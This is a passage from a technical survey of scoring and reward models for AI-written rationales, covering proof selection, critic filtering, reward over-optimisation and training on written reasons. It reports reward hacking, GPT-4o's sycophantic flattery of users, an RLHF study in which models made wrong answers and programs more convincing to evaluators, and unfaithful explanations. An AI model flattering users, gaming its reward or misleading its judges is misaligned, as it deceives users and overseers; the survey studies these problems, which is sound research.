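Training on 26 million comparisons doesn't guarantee that a model will score a particular kind of rationale accurately. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on that many, but in tests by Leang and colleagues it was barely better than plain likelihood at choosing solutions on MATH500, and slightly worse on GSM8K.

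## Choosing, discarding and rewarding with the score

A developer can use a scoring model to choose among several rationales, to discard bad ones, or to reward the model that writes them. Choosing is the least demanding use, because the score only has to rank candidates for the same question. Discarding applies one cut-off to every question, so a score of 0.7 has to mean the same thing for all of them. Rewarding is the most demanding use, because training keeps changing the writing model's texts in ways that raise the score, and the score has to stay accurate on texts unlike any that people judged.

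### Choosing one candidate

Dekoninck and colleagues tested four ways of choosing among proofs. They had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems and then judge its own work, and experts graded the results. In this experiment the experts did not see o4-mini's lists of possible problems, which might have biased them towards its choices. The four methods were:

- **Verdict:** o4-mini says whether each proof is correct, and the system takes any proof that passes.
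- **Mark:** o4-mini gives each proof 0 to 7 points, and the system takes one with the highest mark.
- **Knockout:** o4-mini compares two proofs at a time, and the better one goes on to the next round until one is left.
- **All pairs:** o4-mini compares every proof with every other, a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings, and the system takes the proof with the highest rating.

Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. The conventional methods raised this to 36%, and comparing all pairs raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which experts had graded all eight proofs, both ranking methods did about 10 points better than verdicts or marks, and comparing all pairs did about 3 points better than the knockout. On a larger set of 134 problems, comparing all pairs improved accuracy by 17 points. The samples are small, but every method chose from the same proofs, so the differences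 between methods are more reliable than the percentages.

Verdicts do worse because they leave ties. Suppose that a quarter of the proofs are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the flawed ones. The judge then accepts equal numbers of correct and flawed proofs, so a random pick from those that pass is correct only half the time. Writing more proofs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't raise the share of passing proofs that are correct. With these invented figures, accuracy is 25% with one proof, 48% with five and 50% with eight, and it can never exceed 50%. In the experiment, verdicts and marks likewise stopped improving after about five proofs, while the ranking methods were still improving at eight.

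A direct comparison can separate two proofs that both pass. A judge that overlooks a missing case when it reads a proof alone may still prefer another proof that covers it. The 0–7 marks could also have separated the proofs, but o4-mini may have given many of them the same mark, much as Gondara and colleagues found with AI judges on a 0–100 scale.

For eight proofs, the verdict method needs eight judgements, the knockout needs seven comparisons, and the all-pairs method needs 28. The knockout therefore gives most of the benefit with a modest amount of work, although each comparison means reading two proofs.

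### Discarding the bad ones

Choosing among candidates always returns an explanation, and for many questions in the 2022 study, at least one judge rejected the one returned. If a system is allowed to return nothing, it can discard bad candidates instead.

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues used a scoring model this way in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They had GPT-3 write about 6.5 million commonsense inferences, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape", and collected one judgement for each of 10,000 of them. They trained the scoring model, which they call a critic, on 8,000 of these labels and kept the other 2,000 for validation and testing. Two of the researchers, Jack Hessel and Yejin Choi, also worked on the 2022 study.

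They describe the filtered output with the formula

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) × A(x),

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the inference *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If GPT-3 writes three inferences with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the critic rejects the first, the other two end up with 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody has to calculate GPT-3's probabilities to use this formula. Sampling already produces likelier texts more often, so deleting the rejected ones is enough.

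The critic outputs a probability, and a stricter cut-off gives a smaller but cleaner collection. The table shows the share of each collection that people accepted, by majority vote of three judges. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Collection | Inferences | Accepted by people | Accepted inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
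| GPT-3 with critic | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |

The first cut is worthwhile because it removes more bad inferences (about 0.8 million) than good ones (about 0.6 million) and leaves a collection slightly better than the human-written one. The last cut, from 3.0 to 2.5 million inferences, removes about nine good inferences for every bad one, but it can still be worthwhile when good texts are cheap. GPT-3's whole collection cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the human-written one.

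West and colleagues then trained a small language model, GPT-2 XL, on several of the collections. People accepted 78.4% of its inferences when it was trained on the unfiltered collection and 87.5% when it was trained on the most strictly filtered one, which was less than half as large as the unfiltered one. They accepted 81.5% when it was trained on the human-written collection.

The researchers also tried filtering without human labels, using GPT-3's own log-likelihood, either summed or averaged per token. They took the idea from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two phrases occur together than chance would predict, but the score they tested was the same as the likelihood baseline. The trained critic was better at every level of strictness.

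The critic worked partly by spotting awkward phrases and partly by recognising when the two halves of an inference don't fit together, as in "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". Random scores had an average precision of 79.3, a version of the critic that saw both halves but could not relate them reached 87.1, and the full critic reached 94.0. Nearly half of the improvement over random scores therefore came from recognising these mismatches.

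In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of four sources of inferences, with only 1,400 training labels each. Before filtering, people accepted 64.7% of the inferences from T5-11B, a weaker language model, and 79.3% of those from GPT-3. Keeping only the 30% that each critic scored highest raised these rates to 92.2% and 90.0%. The filtered rates each rest on about 90 inferences, too few to rank the two models, but strict filtering evidently made up for T5-11B's lower initial acceptance rate.

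A strict filter is less useful when every question needs an answer. West and colleagues left GPT-3 with the critic out of their comparison with GPT-2 XL because the critic might have rejected everything GPT-3 wrote for some inputs.

### Rewarding the writer

A developer can also train the writing model to produce texts with high scores. Suppose that, among the explanations people judged, the longer ones were usually better, and the scoring model learned to favour length. This does little harm when the scoring model is used to choose among five one-sentence explanations. But if the writing model is rewarded for high scores, it can learn to write longer and longer explanations. The scoring model may give 300-word explanations the highest scores, even though its training included no judgements of explanations that long. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

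The usual measure of how far the writing model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over texts from the new model, of

log [P_new(text) / P_old(text)].

Choosing the best of *n* candidates also changes which texts the user sees. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning can push it much higher.

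Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the texts at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, optimised texts against the smaller models' scores, and then scored the results with the gold model.

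The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) when choosing the best of *n*, and

R = d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which is reached by choosing among about 1,400 candidates. Choosing among more would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

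Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. A text that scores *s* points above average is then expected to be better than average by

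s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, only half of any apparent gain is real, but a higher score still means a better text on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to texts that differ from the training data. In these unfamiliar texts, features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

Methods that use no separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit the results well for models trained with methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging the texts. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

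### How far a given number of labels will stretch

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the damage depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* can improve average quality by no more than

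σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in *K* limits the gain because a model that stays close to its starting point can't improve much. The term in *M* limits it because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and provide no information about any others. Even if the labels identified the best of those responses perfectly, the best of many random draws is only slightly better than the best of half as many.

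The formula suggests letting *K* grow in line with log M. Doubling the labels then justifies about 0.69 more divergence, which means roughly doubling *n* when choosing the best of *n* candidates. The gain in quality grows very slowly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could achieve. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M itself 99.0%, and the square root of M 80.3%. These results are strong evidence of very slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The formula's advantage was clearer with larger reward models.

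The larger datasets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of comparisons. The experiments only covered selecting or reweighting existing responses, not training a writing model.

### Keeping the score accurate during training

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the writing model diverges from its starting point. Developers usually do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

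A better remedy in principle is to collect new judgements on the writing model's latest texts and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that the gold score would rise by βd log k if the constants in their formula stayed the same and the distance *d* were divided equally among *k* rounds. With β = 0.2 and d = 10, two rounds would add 1.4 and four rounds 2.8. They did not test this prediction, but in the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, continuous learning greatly reduced the number of judgements needed, which also suggests that repeated retraining helps.

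Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without new judgements. They reuse the old comparisons, but give more weight to those whose texts the current writing model would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

w = [P_new(winner) × P_new(loser)] / [P_old(winner) × P_old(loser)].

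If training has made the preferred text four times as likely and the other text half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A yes-or-no label concerns a single text, so the same approach would need only one ratio.

The probabilities of whole texts can change by enormous factors, so a few pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prevent this by capping the ratio of new to old probability at 10 and raising it to the power of 0.001. The resulting correction is very small, so a pair that has become 10⁵⁰ times less likely still counts about 89% as much as before.

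They tested the method on summaries of online posts and on chatbot responses, again with a reward model (the "gold model") in place of people. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's text higher than a reference text. In the corrected version, they retrained the reward model twice. Pythia is a family of open-weight language models.

| Writing model and task | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | With corrected reward model |
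|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chatbot responses. Much of the improvement may come from another change. After each retraining, the researchers measured the penalty from the writing model's latest version instead of its original, which allowed the model to move further. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6%, and this change alone raised the score to 67.5%. Adding the corrected reward model gave 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the benefit of the weights is uncertain.

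The method also needs the original model's probability for every text in the training data, so it can't use judgements of texts from unknown models.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

All these experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. With real people, a scoring model can predict approval perfectly and still be a bad reward, because people sometimes approve of bad texts.

OpenAI ran into this with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy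 in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, which in some cases made the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

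Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Such trials measure things like thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences between two responses. A model trained to win users' approval will do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, then began to withdraw it on April 28.

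OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. These measures check the model against something other than the approval it was trained on. OpenAI announced them four days after the withdrawal began, when it was too early to say how well they would work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote computer programs. People then had a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After training, the models were no better at either task, but people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage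 points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs. According to the paper, the trained models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators had designed.

The evidence from the stories has since been seriously questioned. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found from the code that the writing model was given only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't reward correct answers, only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training unchanged, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

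They then gave both models the full story, replaced the original language model with a newer one and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the two reward models used for the stories, and they did not repeat the study with human judges. For the programs, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not rerun the training. The original paper's first author told them that judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They still accept that training on human feedback can give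 a model an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the size of the effect, which is likely to be smaller when the reward model has the information it needs.

In the 2022 study, judges could check most explanations against common knowledge in a few seconds. Nobody can check a long story or a program that way, so a judge may say yes only because the text sounded right. More such labels would make a scoring model better at recognising convincing texts, which makes the problem worse when its score is used as a reward. One remedy is to give judges the sources, tools and time to check what they read. Another is to reward the checking itself, as Shao and colleagues did when they graded their proof judge's criticisms as well as its verdicts.

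## What a high score shows about a rationale

A high score means that people similar to the labellers would probably accept the rationale. The form let the labellers decide what makes an explanation adequate, so Wiegreffe and colleagues measured which other qualities were associated with a yes. They took 250 explanations from each of five sources and had three people rate each one. The sources were CoS-E, ECQA, e-SNLI, and GPT-3's greedy explanations for CommonsenseQA and for SNLI.

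The raters first saw the explanation alone and said whether it was grammatical and whether it was true. An explanation counted as general if they could judge its truth without further information. They then saw the question and answer, and said whether the explanation added anything new, whether it supported the answer, and whether it contained enough information. The acceptability votes came from a separate run. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings put the explanations in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

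| Quality | Rank correlation with acceptability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0.31 | 3,750 |
| General | 0.25 | 3,750 |
| Supports the answer | 0.22 | 2,943 |
| Factually true | 0.17 | 2,958 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 1,761 |
| Adds new information | 0.05 | 3,750 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that no single quality explains the judgement. This is probably right, but noise makes all the correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose two people's ratings of the same explanations correlate at only 0.4, both for grammar and for acceptability. Even if the two questions measured the same thing, one person's grammar ratings would correlate with another's acceptability ratings at only 0.4, so a correlation of 0.31 would be strong.

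The figure for new information is the least reliable. In four of the five sources, Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.09 or lower, so the raters hardly agreed on what counted as new. ECQA also lowers the correlation. Its explanations had the highest rating for new information (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a low one for acceptability (0.1), probably because of its arguments against the wrong options.

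Grammar may rank first largely because of CoS-E, whose explanations were often ungrammatical (−0.3) and nearly always rejected (−0.9). Almost all of GPT-3's greedy explanations were grammatical, so grammar can't be why people accepted some of them and rejected others. A quality that distinguishes GPT-3's explanations from a careless human writer's may not distinguish GPT-3's good explanations from its bad ones.

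### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. People can find a rationale convincing whether or not it is faithful. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 explained correct answers that the researchers had supplied. Wiegreffe and colleagues later removed the explanations from the prompts and had GPT-3 answer the same questions itself. It was right on 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions (guessing would give 20%) and 46% of the SNLI items (guessing would give 33%). They then compared the ratings of its explanations for items it got right and items it got wrong.

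| Rating (−1 to 1) | CommonsenseQA: GPT-3 was right | CommonsenseQA: GPT-3 was wrong | SNLI: GPT-3 was right | SNLI: GPT-3 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supports the answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Factually true | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Adds new information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

If GPT-3 would have answered "theater" to the auditorium question on its own, its explanation of "university campus" can't describe how it reached that answer. People accepted such explanations about as readily as explanations of answers GPT-3 would have given itself. On CommonsenseQA, the explanations supported the answer better when GPT-3 had been right, but on SNLI they supported it better when GPT-3 had been wrong.

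Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. GPT-3 may have learned enough to generate reasonable explanations for several answers, or the usual method of extracting its answers may sometimes miss an answer it could have given. They advise against using its explanations in real products until someone understands the effect better. A user who takes a convincing explanation as a sign of sound reasoning will trust some answers too much, and training a model for approval may make its wrong answers even more persuasive.

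More labels would not solve this problem, because the scoring model's only input is the text. If one model relied on a fact and another guessed, but both wrote the same sentence about that fact, they would get the same score. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model that wrote the rationale, for example by changing the fact the rationale cites and checking whether the answer changes.

A model may write its reasons before its answer without using them to reach it. In the solution about Sam's bread sales, the second step already subtracts 55, the final answer, which the model derives only in the third step. The written steps are therefore unlikely to be a complete record of how the model found the number.

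Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more general case in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They trained language models to compare two chatbot responses by first listing reasons and then naming the better response. When they rewarded only the reasons, for resembling human-written ones, the models' verdicts no longer followed from those reasons.

### Explanations from other tasks

A score that gives no information about faithfulness can still be useful if it predicts people's judgements on tasks the scoring model wasn't trained on. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested this with an 11-billion-parameter acceptability model trained on the SNLI judgements from the 2022 study. They fine-tuned hundreds of small language models to give an answer and an explanation together, then selected 13 of them for a study with human raters.

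The explanations came from three datasets. SICK has short sentence pairs, much like SNLI. VitaminC has factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia. XSUM Hallucination has machine-written summaries of news articles, and the task is to say whether the article supports the summary. For each of the 13 models, the researchers took the first 15 correct predictions for every possible answer. The three datasets have eight possible answers in total, so this gave 1,560 explanations.

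Three people judged whether each explanation justified the answer. A "yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Each person rated only ten explanations, so the study needed 468 people. Yang and colleagues compared the average ratings with the acceptability scores and with those of three general-purpose evaluation models with 8 to 13 billion parameters each. The table shows the rank correlations.

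| Dataset | Acceptability model | Themis | Auto-J | TigerScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 0.466 | 0.400 | −0.011 | −0.220 |
| VitaminC | 0.469 | 0.394 | 0.163 | −0.263 |
| XSUM Hallucination | 0.475 | 0.326 | 0.223 | −0.216 |
| All | 0.484 | 0.387 | 0.123 | −0.219 |

(The researchers treat a lower TigerScore as better, so its negative correlations count in its favour.)

The acceptability model did best on all three datasets, even though Themis had a small advantage because Yang and colleagues tried three versions of it and kept the one that agreed best with the human ratings. This is impressive for a model trained on a few thousand labels from a different dataset. However, the models it beat were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and a strong current model might well do better.

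The correlation of 0.484 falls short of perfect partly because raters disagree. For one SICK item, three of the models wrote the same sentence, saying that the relevant information was missing, and three groups of raters gave it 0.89, 0.78 and 0.22. No scoring model could predict those differences from the text.

On new tasks, the model's ranking of explanations was more reliable than the level of its scores. From SICK to XSUM Hallucination, the average human rating fell from 0.655 to 0.567, but the average acceptability score fell from 0.437 to 0.202. For a summary about a hospital trust's finances, all three raters said yes to five of the 13 explanations, yet those five scored only 0.26 to 0.36, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded them. A team that applies an old scoring model to a new task therefore needs some human judgements from that task to choose a new cut-off.

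The score also seems to favour explanations that resemble the scoring model's training data. Some of the 13 models that wrote explanations were trained on e-SNLI and others on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. Excluding one model that often wrote garbled text, the models trained on e-SNLI had human ratings about 4% higher on average than those trained on e-FEVER, but acceptability scores about 40% higher.

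Yang and colleagues also used a smaller acceptability model to clean training data. They removed explanations that scored below 0.3 and then selected examples as before. For one model trained on e-SNLI, the filter raised the average human rating from 0.621 to 0.679. For one trained on e-FEVER, it raised the rating from 0.589 to 0.611, but unfiltered examples chosen at random scored slightly higher, at 0.623. Each average comes from 120 explanations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Themis scored the filtered version higher in both cases.

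Across 19 datasets, higher acceptability scores went with more accurate answers. This doesn't show that the score can detect wrong answers, because the researchers gave the scoring model the correct answer in every case. A model that had answered wrongly would usually have argued for a different answer, so its explanation would have scored poorly for not fitting the correct one. The comparison with human ratings doesn't show that the score can detect wrong answers either, since all 1,560 explanations accompanied correct predictions.

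### The reasons behind a no

A "no" doesn't record what was wrong with an explanation. Raters in the study by Yang and colleagues also ticked each explanation's shortcomings. Of the shortcomings they ticked, 34% were "too trivial", 26% insufficient justification, 22% invented content, 11% irrelevance and 7% not making sense. A "no" counts as zero whether the explanation is trivial and should say more, or contains invented content that should be removed.

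A scoring model can also learn to give the right verdict without learning the reason, as the proof judges that invented errors did. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared chatbot responses and wrote down their reasons. GPT-5 split the experts' remarks on 1,000 comparisons into separate points, about 4.4 per comparison. Each tested model gave a verdict and listed five reasons. Another model then matched those reasons with the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The result is the share of the experts' points that the tested model recovered, with partial credit for partial matches.

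In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second response. They objected that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response as well. The rationale from o3, the larger model, included three of the experts' four points. The rationale from o3-mini included none of them and instead listed the second response's emoji and clear labels as strengths.

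Over all the comparisons, the two models' verdicts were similarly accurate, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. A valid point that no expert wrote down isn't counted, so the models' other reasons weren't necessarily bad. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its aims. Their results show that models took shortcuts, with no sign that they intended to deceive.

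A second Alibaba team found the same pattern. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that flawed criticism accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small open-weight reward model's.

### Training on written reasons

Both teams used the experts' reasons in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues set the reward to

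R = R_verdict × AP,

where R_verdict is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. AP is the average precision of the model's list of reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match human points come first. Suppose the experts made two points. If the model's first and third reasons match them, AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If its second and third reasons match, AP is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

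They compared this with a reward for the verdict alone, using the same data and two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.

| Model and test | Reward for the verdict | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| 30 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| 30 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

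Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The model recovered 25% of the human points before training, 21% after verdict-only training, and 37% after training with the combined reward. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total under verdict-only training and almost disappeared under the combined reward. Another language model classified these reasons, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the changes.

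The better reward model was also more useful for training a chatbot. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the chatbot scored 69.1 when trained with the combined reward and 62.0 with the verdict-only reward. On the difficult requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

A model may not need to imitate whole written reasons to make these gains. The reward model in *RLBFF*, which learned from yes-or-no verdicts on stated principles, scored less than one point lower on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The comparison is rough because the two projects started from different models, but a yes-or-no verdict seems to lose much less when it comes with a statement of what is being judged.

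Wang, Wang and colleagues had written reasons for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training comparisons. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the main points of the model's criticism overlapped enough with the human's. For the other comparisons, a second model predicted the bonus, and the researchers kept retraining it as the reward model changed. With a model of seven billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, which doesn't match its own seven results.)

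In a smaller experiment, only half of the comparisons had human-written reasons. Giving the bonus only to that half worked worse than giving no bonus. When the other half received predicted bonuses, the model did about as well as when every comparison had human-written reasons.

The written reasons also made criticism easier to check. The researchers labelled 49 examples by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of them when asked directly whether a criticism was sound. When it compared the criticism's main points with those in a human's, the resulting score was right on 92%.

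A model can still exploit a reward based on its reasons. When the researchers rewarded the model for the share of human points it covered, it learned to write far too many criticisms. When they used a measure that penalised extra points, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism. This stopped when they told the model that compared its criticisms with the human points to look for repetition.

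### What reasons cost

Neither team gives a price for written reasons, but in the 2022 study, a form with up to five questions about one explanation took about a minute and paid $0.25, roughly six times the price of a yes-or-no judgement. The $200 that buys 5,000 yes-or-no judgements would buy only 800 of these forms. Written reasons would presumably cost more than these forms.

The two teams disagree about how burdensome this is. Wang, Wang and colleagues call written criticism expensive and hard to collect at scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues reply in effect that good projects already ask annotators for reasons, because justifying a choice makes people judge more carefully. Both can be right, depending on the text. Someone who has spent seven minutes comparing two long responses can add a sentence giving their reason without taking much longer. But when the text is a one-sentence explanation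 that takes eight seconds to judge, writing a reason would take longer than the judgement.

### Whose judgements these were

The judges in the 2022 study each lived in one of five mainly English-speaking countries. Wiegreffe and colleagues used location as a rough test of competence in English. They add that even when a study admits workers from more countries, often over 90% of them are still in the United States or Canada because of how Amazon's marketplace pays people. They warn that other groups may have significantly different standards for explanations, but they give no data on this.

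In the later study by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on the SNLI labels, which came from a handful of people, partly predicted the ratings of 468 others. The original judges' standards therefore can't have been purely personal. But the new raters all had English as their main language and at least an undergraduate degree, so their ratings are poor evidence of how people with other main languages or less education would judge.

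Written reasons may carry over to new annotators less well than verdicts do. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a different group of annotators explain their preferences between pieces of creative writing. Training with the combined reward raised the share of these annotators' points recovered only from 23.9% to 25.3%, compared with a gain of 12 percentage points on HelpSteer3. The smaller gain could be due to the change of subject as easily as the change of people. The researchers had also discarded the samples on which the three annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. The test therefore excluded the cases where people's standards differ most.

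Wang, Wang and colleagues caution that the reasons in HelpSteer3 may not suit people from other regions or cultures. Before relying on a score, a team with a different audience can have some of its own users judge a few hundred rationales and check whether the score predicts their answers as well as it predicted those of the original judges.
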